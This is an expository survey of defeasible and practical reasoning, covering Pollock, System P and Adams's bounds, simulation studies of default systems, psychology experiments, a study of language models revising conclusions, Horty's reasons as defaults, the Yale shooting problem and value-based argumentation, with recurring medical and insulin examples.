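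- Someone was born in Scotland and so is presumably Scottish, and Scots presumably like whisky. But this person is a fitness lover, and fitness lovers presumably do not.

Suppose that in both cases the longer argument's first rule is the weakest of the three and its last rule is the strongest. The weakest-link principle then favours the professor and the conclusion that the fitness lover dislikes whisky. The last-link principle reverses both results. Many people find the last-link principle better for the library case, because the conflict is between two rules about access, and the weakest-link principle better for the whisky case, because doubt about whether the person is Scottish carries over to the conclusion. The doctor's argument about ceftriaxone starts with a question of fact and ends with a rule about what to do, so neither principle obviously suits all of it.

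Pollock also changed his mind about rebutting arguments that are weaker than their targets. In 1995 he held that they have no effect, but by 2001 he thought that their strength should be subtracted from the target's. His example uses two lotteries, one with ten tickets and one with 10,000. In both, ticket 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and the other tickets share the remaining probability equally. The argument that ticket 1 will win because all the others will lose is much stronger in the larger lottery, where each of the others is much less likely to win. Pollock therefore thought that in the larger lottery we have less justification for believing that ticket 1 will lose. But the probability that it will lose is 99.9999% in both, so anyone deciding what to pay for ticket 1 should treat the two lotteries alike. In a later overview of defeasible reasoning, Pollock wrote only that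 his newer proposal or a minor variation of it "may be correct".

### Whether reasons add up

Pollock denied that reasons for belief accrue, or add up. Two independent reports of an assassination usually give us more reason to believe it than one does. But in a community where people confirm one another's statements only when they have made them up together, a second report should make us less confident. So no fixed formula can give the strength of two reports from the strength of each. Pollock instead treated "both of them say so" as a single new reason, whose strength depends on how often such joint reports are true. Without such a reason, he gave the conclusion only as much strength as the stronger argument gave it.

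Under Bayes's rule, multiplying the likelihood ratios for the symptoms and the granulocytes is a form of accrual, and it too depends on how the two findings are related.

Pollock thought that reasons for action normally do accrue, but they can also work against each other. Heat and rain are each a reason to stay at home instead of going jogging, but on a hot day the rain may be refreshing, so the two together can be a reason to go. A single reason can also count for an action in one case and against an action in another. In an example of Jonathan Dancy's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, giving people pleasure is usually a reason for an action, but it counts against an action if they take that pleasure in someone else's suffering.

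Several researchers have tried to allow for such cases. Bart Verheij let reasons for a conclusion combine and weighed the resulting groups against one another. In 2005 Prakken proposed merging all the arguments for a conclusion into one, judging its strength as a whole, and letting it undercut any argument that uses only some of the same reasons. With this method, heat and rain together can be weaker than either alone. But somebody has to judge each combination, and ten reasons have 1,023 possible combinations. In practice people assume that reasons add up unless they know of some interaction, and that assumption is itself a default.

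### Walton's critical questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton approached defeasible arguments without formal logic. He catalogued dozens of common patterns, which he called argumentation schemes, and gave each a list of critical questions. One of the best known is the argument from expert opinion:

- E is an expert in a field that includes claim A.
- E says that A is true.
- So it is plausible that A is true.

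Its critical questions are:

1. How credible is E as an expert?
2. Is E an expert in the field to which A belongs?
3. What exactly did E say that implies A?
4. Is E personally trustworthy?
5. Do other experts agree?
6. What evidence does E have?

Suppose a neurologist tells the doctor that the patient has viral meningitis. If the doctor asks what she meant, she may say that this is just one possibility, which undermines the second premise. Asking other experts may produce a rebutting defeater. If the doctor asks about her evidence and learns that she has not seen the white-cell count, the doctor has an undercutting defeater.

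Prakken shows how to turn such a scheme into a defeasible rule of ASPIC+, using a similar scheme for witnesses: what a witness says is presumably true, unless the witness is not credible. He then considers a witness, John, who says that he himself is not credible. The resulting argument undercuts itself, but Prakken does not want to discard it, because we would then have to accept whatever else John says, such as that the suspect stabbed the victim, even though he denies his own credibility. Under both grounded and preferred semantics, the argument remains undecided and prevents us from relying on the rest of John's testimony.

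Critical questions help people find defeaters, but a list of them does not settle how many to ask before relying on a conclusion. Pollock observed that a reasoner may have to withdraw a conclusion without receiving any new information, because further thought can reveal a defeater that nobody had noticed. A conclusion is therefore undefeated only relative to the arguments constructed so far, and a doctor who should give antibiotics within the hour has little time to construct more.

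## How well defeasible rules perform

Before we can measure how often a defeasible rule leads to error, we have to say how often a default itself may fail. Ernest Adams read "if A, then normally B" as the claim that the conditional probability P(B | A) is high. He had argued early on that truth tables are a poor guide to inferences with "if", and Adams (1965) proposed judging them by whether the premises justify the conclusion. For example, by the truth table, "this patient does not have malaria" implies "if this patient has malaria, malaria is harmless", but accepting the first statement gives no reason to accept the second.

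### What System P guarantees

The uncertainty of a default is the proportion of A's that are not B. Adams proved that the sum rule for valid arguments has a counterpart for defaults. If System P derives "if C, then normally D" from *n* defaults, then

1 − P(D | C) ≤ [1 − P(B₁ | A₁)] + … + [1 − P(Bₙ | Aₙ)].

He also proved the converse, that System P can derive every default for which this limit holds whatever the probabilities are.

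Suppose that 90% of patients with some illness have a fever and 90% have a stiff neck. The rule And lets us conclude that they normally have both. Out of 100 patients, ten lack the fever and ten lack the stiff neck, so at least 80 have both. Cautious monotony lets us conclude that patients with the illness and a fever normally have a stiff neck. Adams's limit again guarantees 80%, but the true minimum is about 89%, because at worst all ten patients without a stiff neck are among the 90 with a fever, which leaves 80 out of 90.

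As with the premises of a valid argument, the uncertainties of defaults add up, so ten defaults at 90% guarantee nothing about how often the conclusion holds. Many everyday defaults are also much weaker than 90%. The rule "mostly granulocytes, so bacterial meningitis" was right in 57% of the Dutch episodes, and a conclusion that combines it with another default of the same strength is only guaranteed to be right at least 14% of the time. Billington objected to the rule Or with a case in which two defaults at 60% led to a conclusion at 43%. That case is compatible with Adams's theorem, which guarantees only 20% there.

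The theorem does not cover rational closure. If 90% of birds fly and 10% are green, it is possible that no green bird flies, so knowing that most birds fly does not guarantee any minimum probability above zero that a green bird flies.

### Four systems in random worlds

Gerhard Schurz, who developed meta-induction, and the philosopher Paul Thorn used computer simulations to see how badly such unguaranteed inferences turn out. They published a first set in 2012. Thorn and Schurz (2013), in *A Utility Based Evaluation of Logico-Probabilistic Systems*, repeated it with a new way of scoring. They compared four systems, each of which draws all the conclusions of the one before it and usually more:

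- **System O** replaces And with a much weaker rule, so that a conclusion is always at least as probable as the least probable default behind it. If a drug works for 80% of men and 90% of women, it works for at least 80% of people.
- **System P** has the rules that Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor set out.
- **System Z** is Pearl's version of rational closure.
- **System QC** (for "quasi-classical") treats every default as if it had no exceptions. From "birds normally fly" and "penguins are normally birds" it concludes that penguins fly, even if another default says that they normally do not.

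Thorn and Schurz assigned each conclusion a minimum probability. For System O this was the probability of the least probable default used, and for the other systems it was 1 minus the sum of the defaults' uncertainties. Only O and P guarantee these minimums. The minimum for System Z holds if exceptions to each default are no more common among the cases the conclusion covers than among those the default covers. In the bird example, this means that flightless birds are no more common among green birds than among birds in general.

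Each simulated world had four yes-or-no properties, which can combine in 16 ways. The computer picked the probability of the first property at random between 0 and 1, then the probability of the second separately among things with and without the first, and so on, for 15 random numbers in all. It then randomly selected between one and four defaults from those that reached a chosen level of probability in that world, and gave them to the four systems. The levels ranged from 50% to 99.99%, and there were 1,000 worlds for each combination of level and number of defaults. The systems could draw up to 464 different conclusions.

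Thorn and Schurz scored each conclusion by comparing its stated minimum, *r*, with its true probability, *p*. Their main scores were these:

- **Accuracy:** 1/3 − |r − p|. Two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average, so pure guessing earns about zero.
- **Price is right**, after the American game show: *r* if the minimum is not too high, and p − r, a negative number, if it is.
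- **Betting:** the average gain of someone who is offered, at a random price between $0 and $1, a ticket that pays $1 if the conclusion holds, and who buys it whenever the price is below *r*. This comes to pr − r²/2, multiplied by the probability that the default's condition is met, since otherwise the bet is off.

The three scores treat the same mistake very differently. The betting scores below assume that the condition is always met.

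| True probability | Stated minimum | Accuracy | Price is right | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.390 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.03 | −0.30 | 0.135 |
| 40% | 90% | −0.17 | −0.50 | −0.045 |

On the first two scores, the conclusions that only System QC drew lost points on average at every setting. On the betting score, Z and QC both did far better than O and P, and QC often beat Z when the defaults were weak. Thorn and Schurz suspected that this success came from the betting score's leniency, since it can reward even a large overstatement. So they scored three methods that ignored the defaults, including one that stated a minimum of 50% for everything. All three averaged more points per conclusion than QC's additional conclusions, but fewer than those Z added to P's.

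### Bold and cautious rules

In a later set of simulations, Thorn and Schurz (2016), in *Qualitative probabilistic inference under varied entropy levels*, gave the systems three defaults of at least 90% and varied how orderly the worlds were. They measured this by entropy, which in these worlds is 4 when all 16 combinations are equally probable and 0 when one of them is certain. At entropy 3, close to the average of the earlier simulations, the totals per world were as follows:

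| Conclusions | Number | Minimum too high | Accuracy | Price is right | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System O | 3.1 | 0 | 1.04 | 2.94 | 0.47 |
| Added by P | 0.2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Added by Z | 23.2 | 16.0 | 4.44 | 3.7 | 1.29 |
| Added by QC | 20.9 | 20.2 | −3.62 | −9.9 | −0.03 |

The safe systems add little, since their average of 3.3 conclusions includes the three defaults they started from. System Z set the minimum probability too high for more than two thirds of its additional conclusions, but its minimums were only about 14 percentage points from the true values on average, compared with about 51 for QC. Thorn and Schurz suggest subtracting a correction from Z's minimums, but they had not yet tried this.

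QC does badly because its additional conclusions ignore known exceptions. Adams had already argued in 1965 that truth-table reasoning with "if" is safe unless learning the conclusion's condition would make us withdraw a premise. For example, learning that a bird is a penguin would make us withdraw the premise that it flies.

In very orderly worlds, System Z's minimums became much less accurate, and at entropy 0.5 they were off by about 39 points. Its betting score still kept rising as the worlds became more orderly, because inferring "green birds fly" from "birds fly" tends to go wrong when green birds are rare, and bets seldom depend on conclusions about rare birds. That score is little reassurance to a doctor whose patient has a rare condition, because the inherited default is likely to be wrong about that patient.

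The betting score also treats every price as equally likely, but a doctor who overstates a probability does harm only if the treatment threshold lies between the stated probability and the true one.

Thorn, Eichhorn and colleagues, in *Qualitative Probabilistic Inference with Default Inheritance*, used the same method on the drowning problem. They tested MinC, which gives each default a penalty and ranks a situation by the total penalty of the defaults it breaks. Unlike rational closure, MinC allows us to infer that penguins have wings. With four defaults of at least 90%, over 5,000 worlds, MinC yielded 139,197 conclusions and System Z yielded 133,602. The 5,631 conclusions that only MinC yielded had an average accuracy score of 0.003, which is no better than guessing, while those that Z added to P averaged 0.136. MinC's additions averaged 0.082 with defaults of at least 50% and 0.152 with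 defaults of at least 99%. Thorn and colleagues consider the system promising.

These results count against MinC as a general policy, but we can learn little from them about penguins. The computer linked the properties at random, whereas birds share wings, feathers and eggs because of common descent. People who write defaults usually choose groups whose members resemble one another in many ways, so inherited conclusions may well be more accurate in practice than in these worlds. The simulation left such groups out, so we can't use it to estimate the difference.

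### Do people reason this way?

In Ruth Byrne's 1989 experiment, participants read that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has one. Virtually all of them agreed that she will study late in the library, which follows by modus ponens. Other participants also read that she will study late there if the library stays open. Only 38% of them drew the conclusion, although they still had both original premises. Cariani and Rips review this and later experiments in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*. In the later experiments, typically about half of the participants accepted the conclusion when such a premise was added.

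Whether people withdraw a conclusion depends on the content of an added premise, even when its form stays the same. Suppose people are told that if it was raining, Alicia got wet, and that it was raining. Many withdraw the conclusion that she got wet when they are also told that she got wet if she forgot her umbrella. Adding instead the premise that she got wet if she fell into the pond has almost no effect. The umbrella premise suggests a way for the first rule to fail, much like an undercutting defeater, while the pond premise only gives another way to get wet.

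The pattern reverses when people infer from Alicia being wet that it rained, which is affirming the consequent. The pond then makes them more doubtful, as a rival explanation should, and the umbrella does not. There is less evidence for this reversal than for the original pattern.

Some psychologists conclude that people use a non-monotonic logic. Cariani and Rips propose instead that "if" allows no exceptions but applies only to the situations under discussion, and that mentioning the library's opening hours brings in situations where it is shut. They report that the effect persists when the instructions ask only whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are, which makes it harder to dismiss the result as participants merely reporting what they find likely. The result could still have Harman's kind of explanation, in which people recognise that the conclusion follows but have stopped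 believing the first premise. Harman's explanation and a non-monotonic logic both predict that fewer people will accept the conclusion, so we can't tell which is right by counting how many do.

In *Nonmonotonicity and Human Probabilistic Reasoning*, Pfeifer and Kleiter (2007) ran four experiments using percentages to test cautious monotony, Cut, right weakening and three patterns that hold in classical logic but fail for defaults, including the step from "birds fly" to "green birds fly". For the rules of System P, the percentages in the premises limit the percentage in the conclusion. For example, if 90% of A's are B, and 90% of the A's that are B are also C, then between 81% and 91% of A's are C. For the step to green birds, any answer from 0% to 100% is consistent with the premise. Pfeifer and Kleiter concluded that people's answers fit non-monotonic reasoning better than classical reasoning.

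Earlier experiments by the same researchers tested And, Or and left logical equivalence, and people's answers agreed relatively well with the calculated limits. In one task, 70% of a tourist party from Alsace speak French and 60% speak German, and participants had to say how many speak both. The answer must lie between 30% and 60%. Relatively few people went above the upper limit in these experiments. This is surprising because, in a famous study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, about 80% of participants broke the laws of probability by ranking "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". People may find this mistake easier to avoid when they are given percentages.

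An answer can also easily fall between 30% and 60% by luck, so one in that range is weak evidence that someone followed the rule. And people can respect these limits without accepting System P as a set of rules for belief. Pfeifer and Kleiter count a default as acceptable if its probability is above 50%. The rule And fails on that reading, as Billington's lottery showed.

### Language models

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested whether AI language models withdraw conclusions when they should. Their program generated 900 conversations about invented objects with made-up names, so that no model could rely on remembered facts. Each conversation began with background rules and a question, such as whether a certain object has a certain property. New facts then arrived one at a time, and after each one the model had to answer yes, no or unknown. In some conversations it also had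 to say whether the fact strengthened or weakened the case. An algorithm supplied the correct answers by letting more specific information override more general information and answering "unknown" when a conflict remained. The nine models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, four versions of Gemma 4, two of Llama 3.1, and Qwen3-32B, run both with and without extended reasoning. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

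In the conversations about defaults, GPT-5.1 answered correctly about 97% of the time when a new fact supported its earlier conclusion, but only 3.5% of the time when the fact defeated it. GPT-5-mini labelled 95% of the defeating facts as weakening the case, yet answered the main question correctly in only 20% of those turns. Extended reasoning cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy gap between supporting and defeating facts from 67 percentage points to less than one. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about a fact's effect before asking for the conclusion, the largest Gemma model recognised only 26% of the defeating facts, compared with 97% when they asked for the conclusion first.

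## Logics for deciding what to do

The simulations and experiments tested conclusions about what is true. A doctor's reasoning has to end in an action, and its premises include the doctor's desires as well as beliefs. Wanting the patient to recover is a good reason to give antibiotics but no reason to believe that the patient will recover. If two drugs are equally good, the doctor can pick either one, but if two diagnoses are equally well supported, the doctor should not just pick one to believe.

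### Aristotle's doctor

Aristotle gave examples of reasoning that ends in action, which philosophers call practical syllogisms. According to *Is There Anything Logically Distinctive About Practical Syllogisms?*, he treated them only in short passages of three works, and the conclusion is either an action or a statement that one should do something, with the action following at once. An example based on his *Metaphysics*, which Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, takes from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, runs roughly as follows:

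1. The doctor wants to heal this man.
2. Balancing his humours (the bodily fluids that Greek medicine held responsible for health) will heal him.
3. Heating him will balance his humours.
4. Rubbing him will heat him.
5. So the doctor rubs him.

This is invalid as a deduction because it affirms the consequent three times. The man might recover without anyone rubbing him. Kaneko (2024), in *Practical Syllogisms*, finds the same fault in the modern pattern, in which someone wants *q*, believes that *p* will bring about *q*, and therefore does *p*.

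One way out is to treat the argument as ordinary reasoning towards the belief "I ought to rub him". *The Practicality of Practical Inference* (Small 2022) recounts Elizabeth Anscombe's complaint that philosophers commonly took this for granted. Broome, in *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, still thinks that reasoning about action is much like reasoning about belief. But to make the argument valid we would have to add a premise such as "the doctor ought to do everything that would heal this man", which is false if a warm bath would heal him just as well.

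### Kenny's logic of satisfactoriness

In 1966 Kenny called for rules that never lead from a satisfactory plan to an unsatisfactory one, instead of rules that never lead from truth to falsehood. A plan is satisfactory relative to a set of goals if the plan and the known facts together imply that every goal is met.

The doctor can then reason backwards from the goal. Balancing the man's humours ensures that he is healed, so it is a satisfactory plan. Heating him ensures that his humours are balanced, and rubbing him ensures that he is heated, so those plans are satisfactory too. Each step goes from a result to something sufficient for it, which makes affirming the consequent the correct rule. But modus ponens fails. Giving an antibiotic through a drip may be a satisfactory plan for curing an infection, and it requires inserting a needle, but inserting a needle is not by itself a satisfactory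 plan.

If the man has burns on his back and the doctor also wants to avoid hurting him, rubbing still heals him but no longer meets every goal. The conclusion then fails, although all the original premises are still true. In Kenny's logic, adding a goal can therefore defeat a conclusion, but adding a fact cannot, because the definition relies on ordinary implication, which is monotonic.

Critics can object that Kenny's logic permits far too much, since if rubbing the man ensures that he is healed, so does rubbing him and stealing his purse. But the second plan is satisfactory only relative to the goal of healing him, and the inference fails once we add the goal of not stealing. Calling a plan satisfactory means only that it is good enough for the goals on the list, not that anyone must carry it out.

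That answers the example, but it requires the doctor to list every goal a plan might frustrate, which is as hopeless as listing every exception to "birds fly". Thomason concludes that Kenny identified an important kind of reasoning but that his account of validity does not match it. The logic also does not help when goals conflict, since no feasible plan is then satisfactory.

### Horty's theory of reasons

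W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that many duties are only prima facie, meaning that they hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. John Horty developed this idea with default logic in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). On his account, a fact is a reason for an action if a default links them, and defaults can have different ranks.

Suppose a doctor has promised to have dinner with a friend at seven. At half past six a patient arrives with suspected meningitis, and no other doctor is available. There are two defaults:

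- **P:** If you have promised to go to dinner, go.
- **T:** If a patient needs urgent treatment and nobody else can give it, stay.

T has the higher rank, and the doctor cannot both go and stay. To find out what the doctor ought to do, we choose a set of defaults and work out which defaults are binding for someone who follows that set. A default is binding if it meets three conditions:

- Its "if" part follows from the facts and the conclusions of the chosen defaults.
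- The opposite of its conclusion does not follow from them.
- No higher-ranked default whose "if" part is met has a conclusion that rules it out.

The set is acceptable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding.

| Chosen set | Binding defaults | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | T | No |
| P | None | No |
| T | T | Yes |
| P and T | None | No |

The doctor ought to stay. If the two defaults had the same rank, {P} and {T} would both be acceptable. Horty gives two readings of such a case. In the first, the doctor ought to go and also ought to stay, and so fails in some duty whatever the doctor does. In the second, the doctor's only obligation is to do one or the other.

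A reason can also stop counting without being outweighed. If the friend phones to cancel, the promise no longer counts at all. The cancellation is an undercutting defeater, which Horty represents with a special kind of default that excludes other defaults. If instead a second doctor arrives, T no longer applies and the first doctor ought to go to dinner after all. Horty also lets defaults determine how defaults are ranked, so a hospital policy that emergencies take priority over private appointments can be a reason for ranking T above P.

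This account shows clearly how one duty overrides another, but it does not supply the ranking. It also ignores probability. Nearly every patient with a headache has some chance of meningitis, so whoever writes T faces the treatment threshold problem again and has to decide how strong the suspicion must be before the default applies.

### Rankings instead of numbers

Setting a threshold requires probabilities and a measure of how good or bad each outcome is, and people often have neither. In Thomason's example of a factory's daily schedule, sales staff care most about delivery dates and production managers about keeping the machines busy, so there may be no single measure of value that both would accept. Qualitative decision theory attempts to solve such problems using only rankings.

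Craig Boutilier's logic, published in 1994, ranks possible situations by how normal they are and, separately, by how desirable they are. The agent first uses defaults to work out what the situation would normally be, then aims for the best result it can bring about in that situation. Someone who lives in a dry place and has seen no forecast will leave the umbrella at home, because the best of the normal situations is a dry day with no umbrella to carry.

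Thomason's *Desires and Defaults* (2000) uses defaults for both beliefs and desires. Suppose that rain normally makes me wet and that I normally want to stay dry. If I treated the two defaults alike, one extension would say that I will stay dry just because I want to. Thomason rules out such wishful thinking by giving beliefs priority when they conflict with desires. The remaining desires become goals for a planner.

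Dubois, Fargier and Perny (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty*, worked out what follows if a decision rule may use only rankings. Their central rule, likely dominance, prefers one act to another if the situations in which the first has the better outcome are, taken together, more plausible than those in which the second does.

This looks harmless, but it restricts what "more plausible" can mean. Suppose that exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and that three acts have these outcomes:

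| Act | If A | If B | If C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best | Middle | Worst |
| 2 | Middle | Worst | Best |
| 3 | Worst | Best | Middle |

Act 1 does better than act 2 if A or B happens. Act 2 does better than act 3 if A or C happens. Act 1 does better than act 3 only if A happens. Suppose A has a probability of 40% and B and C have 30% each, and "more plausible" means "more probable". Then likely dominance ranks act 1 above act 2 by 70% to 30%, act 2 above act 3 by the same margin, and act 3 above act 1 by 60% to 40%, so its preferences are circular.

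To avoid such circles, we must count A as more plausible than "B or C" whenever it is more plausible than B and more plausible than C. Repeating this step shows that no number of less plausible cases can outweigh a more plausible one. System P's And rule depends on the same assumption, which lotteries violate.

Likely dominance and Boutilier's approach can both recommend a treatment whose risk outweighs its benefit. In the earlier example, ceftriaxone would cure a patient's minor infection a day or two sooner than another drug. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 such patients tolerate it, a gain of 1 each, and that one dies, a loss of 10,000. Giving it to all of them produces a total of 999 − 10,000 = −9,001, or about −9 per patient, so by expected utility the doctor should use the other drug. Likely dominance selects ceftriaxone because it is more plausible that the patient will tolerate it than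 that they won't. Boutilier's approach also selects it, because the patient would normally tolerate it. Both would do so even if the death counted as a thousand times worse, because death is already ranked last.

One remedy is to grade plausibility and value on the same scale. In possibility theory, an event is as plausible as its most plausible case. A cautious rule then discounts a bad outcome only to the extent that it is implausible. On a scale from 0 to 4, the rule reverses each situation's plausibility, so that 4 becomes 0 and 1 becomes 3, and takes the higher of this number and the value of the act's outcome in that situation. The act's score is the lowest result across all situations.

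Suppose the fatal reaction has plausibility 1 and value 0, a quick recovery has value 4, and a slower recovery on the other drug has value 3. Ceftriaxone gets 4 if the patient tolerates it and 3 if not, so it scores 3. The other drug also scores 3. The possible death now lowers ceftriaxone's score, but the two drugs tie. Dubois and Fargier, in *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty*, find that rules of this kind are indecisive, too adventurous or too coarse. A doctor who has even rough numerical estimates does better using them.

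### The frame problem

All these methods assume that we know what each action would lead to, which is harder to work out than it seems when a plan has several steps. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) gives the example of John, who wakes up and then eats breakfast. We can't deduce that he is still awake, because nobody has stated that eating breakfast leaves people awake. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. With 100 facts and 50 actions, we might need up to 5,000 statements that a given action leaves a given fact unchanged.

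McCarthy and Hayes also met the qualification problem, which is that the conditions for an action to succeed can't all be listed. A drip delivers an antibiotic only if the tube is clear, the bag contains the right drug, the pump has power, and so on. A planner has to check a few important conditions and presume that the rest hold.

Defaults seemed to be the answer to both. McCarthy proposed the rule that a fact persists through an event unless it is abnormal in relation to that event, together with a method called circumscription, which assumes that there are no more abnormalities than the facts require. Hanks and McDermott tested this on a story that became known as the Yale shooting problem. A person is alive at the start. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots. The only other information is as follows:

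- Loading a gun makes it loaded.
- Shooting a person with a loaded gun kills them, and being alive is then abnormal in relation to the shot.
- Facts persist unless they are abnormal in relation to an event.

The person should be dead at the end, and we get this result if we reason forwards in time. We need not treat anything as abnormal during the loading or the waiting, so the person is still alive and the gun still loaded. The shot then kills the person, which requires one abnormality.

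But we can also work backwards. If being alive is not abnormal in relation to the shot, the gun must have been unloaded when the person fired it. Since it was loaded before the wait, being loaded must have been abnormal in relation to waiting. This version also has just one abnormality.

| After | Intended story | Unintended story |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Alive | Alive |
| Loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
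| Waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| Shooting | Dead | Alive |

We cannot remove the abnormality from either story without contradicting the information given, so both are allowed under circumscription. We can therefore conclude only that the person ends up either alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott showed that Reiter's default logic gives the same two stories as extensions. Here a single rule conflicts with itself when we apply it at different times, unlike in the Nixon diamond, where two different rules conflict.

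### Causes

Yoav Shoham's solution was to prefer stories in which abnormal changes happen as late as possible. That excludes the unintended story, because in it the gun becomes unloaded before the shot. Hanks and McDermott objected that after a wait of several years, it would be reasonable to think the gun was no longer loaded. Henry Kautz pointed out that if you park your car in the evening and it has gone by morning, this preference implies that the thief took it at the last possible moment.

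Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that its user can specify which abnormalities to avoid first. Hanks and McDermott replied that the result then came entirely from the preference for late changes, and that expressing this preference in a more complicated logic did not justify it.

Later solutions appeal to causes. *Causal Theories of Action and Change* (McCain and Turner 1997) gives a language for causal rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the principle behind it, which is that everything that holds must have a cause, apart from facts that we exempt, such as the starting conditions and people's actions. A fact that continues to hold from one moment to the next counts as having a cause. In the intended story, the gun stays loaded by persistence and the shot causes the death. In the unintended one, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait without any cause,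 so we reject that story.

Lenhart Schubert defends a deductive alternative in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite* (1994). He uses statements that list everything that could bring about a given change, for example that a loaded gun becomes unloaded only if somebody unloads it or fires it. Nobody did either during the wait, so the gun was still loaded. With 100 facts, this takes at most 200 statements, one for each fact becoming true and one for each becoming false. However, the conclusion depends on the lists being complete, and nobody can be sure that they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about the causal approach, that we seldom know two facts are causally unrelated and usually just presume it. This presumption is a second default on top of persistence.

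Plans also affect the predictions that justify them. In a puzzle that Drew McDermott published in 1982, Little Nell is tied to a railway track and Dudley sets out to rescue her. *The Little Nell Problem* (Thomason 2016) discusses how Dudley's beliefs and intentions interact. Because he expects to succeed, he can predict that Nell will be safe, but he could then conclude that she does not need rescuing and stay at home. A doctor would make the same mistake by cancelling a patient's antibiotics because the patient was expected to recover with them. The remedy is to ask what would happen without the plan, which again requires causal knowledge.

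### Whose insulin?

People who agree about the effects of an action may still disagree about whether to do it. In *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney build on Walton's schemes and treat a proposal as a presumption that opponents can test with critical questions. The proposal has the form "in these circumstances, do this action, which will lead to those new circumstances, achieve this goal and promote this value". An opponent may ask whether the circumstances are as described, whether the action would have that effect, whether the goal could be reached another way, and whether the action would damage some other value.

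Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon have applied the approach to a case from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will soon fall into a coma. He can get into the house of Carla, another diabetic, who is out. May he take some of hers? There are three arguments to start with:

- **A:** Hal should take the insulin, because it will save him. (value: life)
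- **B:** He should not, because it belongs to Carla. (value: property)
- **C:** He should not, because Carla may run out and die. (value: life)

A conflicts with both B and C. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation*, which extends Dung's framework, an attack fails if the audience prefers the value of the attacked argument to the value of the attacker. For an audience that ranks life above property, B's attack on A fails and A defeats B. An audience with the opposite ranking accepts B. The ranking cannot settle the conflict between A and C, because both appeal to life.

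Hal needs facts to settle that. If he finds that Carla has plenty of insulin in reserve, C fails for every audience. Bench-Capon ensures this by giving factual arguments the value "truth", which every audience must rank first, so nobody can reject a fact because of what they care about.

If Carla's supply is low, the result depends partly on what she does, because she will come to no harm if she checks it in time and buys more. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments About Action*, allow for this by modelling what happens under each combination of the agents' choices. Hal first sets out the possible situations, then decides which one he is in, and then argues about what to do. Critical questions can now also concern Carla's choices, and may lead him to a better plan, such as taking one dose and leaving a note.

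Hal could also replace the insulin afterwards, which would answer much of B. The original scheme could not account for this because it covered only the situation immediately after the action. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Taking the Long View* adds arguments about later consequences. *States, goals and values* (2016) represents goals more fully, so that two people can record a disagreement about what would count as achieving a goal.

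Ranking values has the same defect as ranking outcomes, though. An audience that puts life above property must let Hal take the insulin to avoid certain death, but it must also let him empty a pharmacy to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of dying. To treat the two cases differently, the audience would have to consider how likely Hal is to die and how much he is taking.

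## Unsolved problems in a logic for practical decisions

Most people would agree with a logic that let Hal take one dose of insulin to avoid certain death but forbade him to empty a pharmacy over a tiny risk. Their agreement is weak evidence that the logic would be right about the next case, where judgements may differ. A deductive rule must never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and this test does not depend on anyone's judgement of cases. Nobody has found a test for defeasible rules that is as widely accepted.

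### A standard of correctness

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn made this point against Pollock in 2002. Pollock gave precise rules for when a defeater overturns an argument, but Spohn argued that Pollock could defend them only by appealing to intuitions about what a reasonable person would conclude in particular cases. Spohn compared Pollock's theory to C. I. Lewis's early work on modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Lewis proposed several sets of axioms but had no independent way to check them until Saul Kripke and others supplied a theory of what the axioms were about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the criticism is equally fair when applied to default logic.

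A good standard would be independent of the rules it judges. It would also have to be one that everyday defaults can meet, and it would have to support enough conclusions to be useful.

Spohn's own candidate is ranking theory, which Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn present in *Ranking Theory* as a foundation for defeasible reasoning. Each possibility gets a number for how firmly we disbelieve it, with 0 for no disbelief. A claim's rank is the lowest rank among the possibilities in which it is true, and we believe a claim if its negation ranks above 0. Suppose the possibility that Tweety is a flying bird but not a penguin has rank 0, that he is a flightless penguin 1, and that he is a flying penguin 2. We then believe that Tweety flies. If we learn that he is a penguin, we drop the first possibility and subtract 1 from the ranks of the other two. The flightless penguin now has rank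 0 and the flying penguin rank 1, so we believe that Tweety does not fly.

Ranking theory gives clear conditions for coherent belief, but it has the same lottery problem as System P. If, for each of 1,000 discharged patients, "this patient will return" has rank 1, then "at least one will return" also has rank 1, and we have to believe that nobody will. Spohn has also used the theory to treat the practical syllogism as defeasible reasoning.

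Hofweber (2007), in *Validity, paradox, and the ideal of deductive logic*, calls a rule strictly valid if every instance preserves truth. A rule is generically valid if its instances preserve truth as a generic claim, which allows exceptions, just as "bears are dangerous" is true even though some bears are not. He proposed generic validity for deductive rules, to handle sentences like "This sentence is false", but it seems to suit defaults even better.

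As a standard for defaults, however, it requires us to know when a generalisation with exceptions is true. Båve points out that "mosquitoes carry malaria" seems true although few of them do, while "books are paperbacks" seems false although most are. People want a defeasible logic partly to explain such generalisations, so it can hardly assume the explanation. Hofweber also holds that the exceptions to a rule are the instances that fail, and that we can tell whether a particular bear is an exception only by finding out whether it is dangerous. That does not help someone who has to decide whether to approach the bear.

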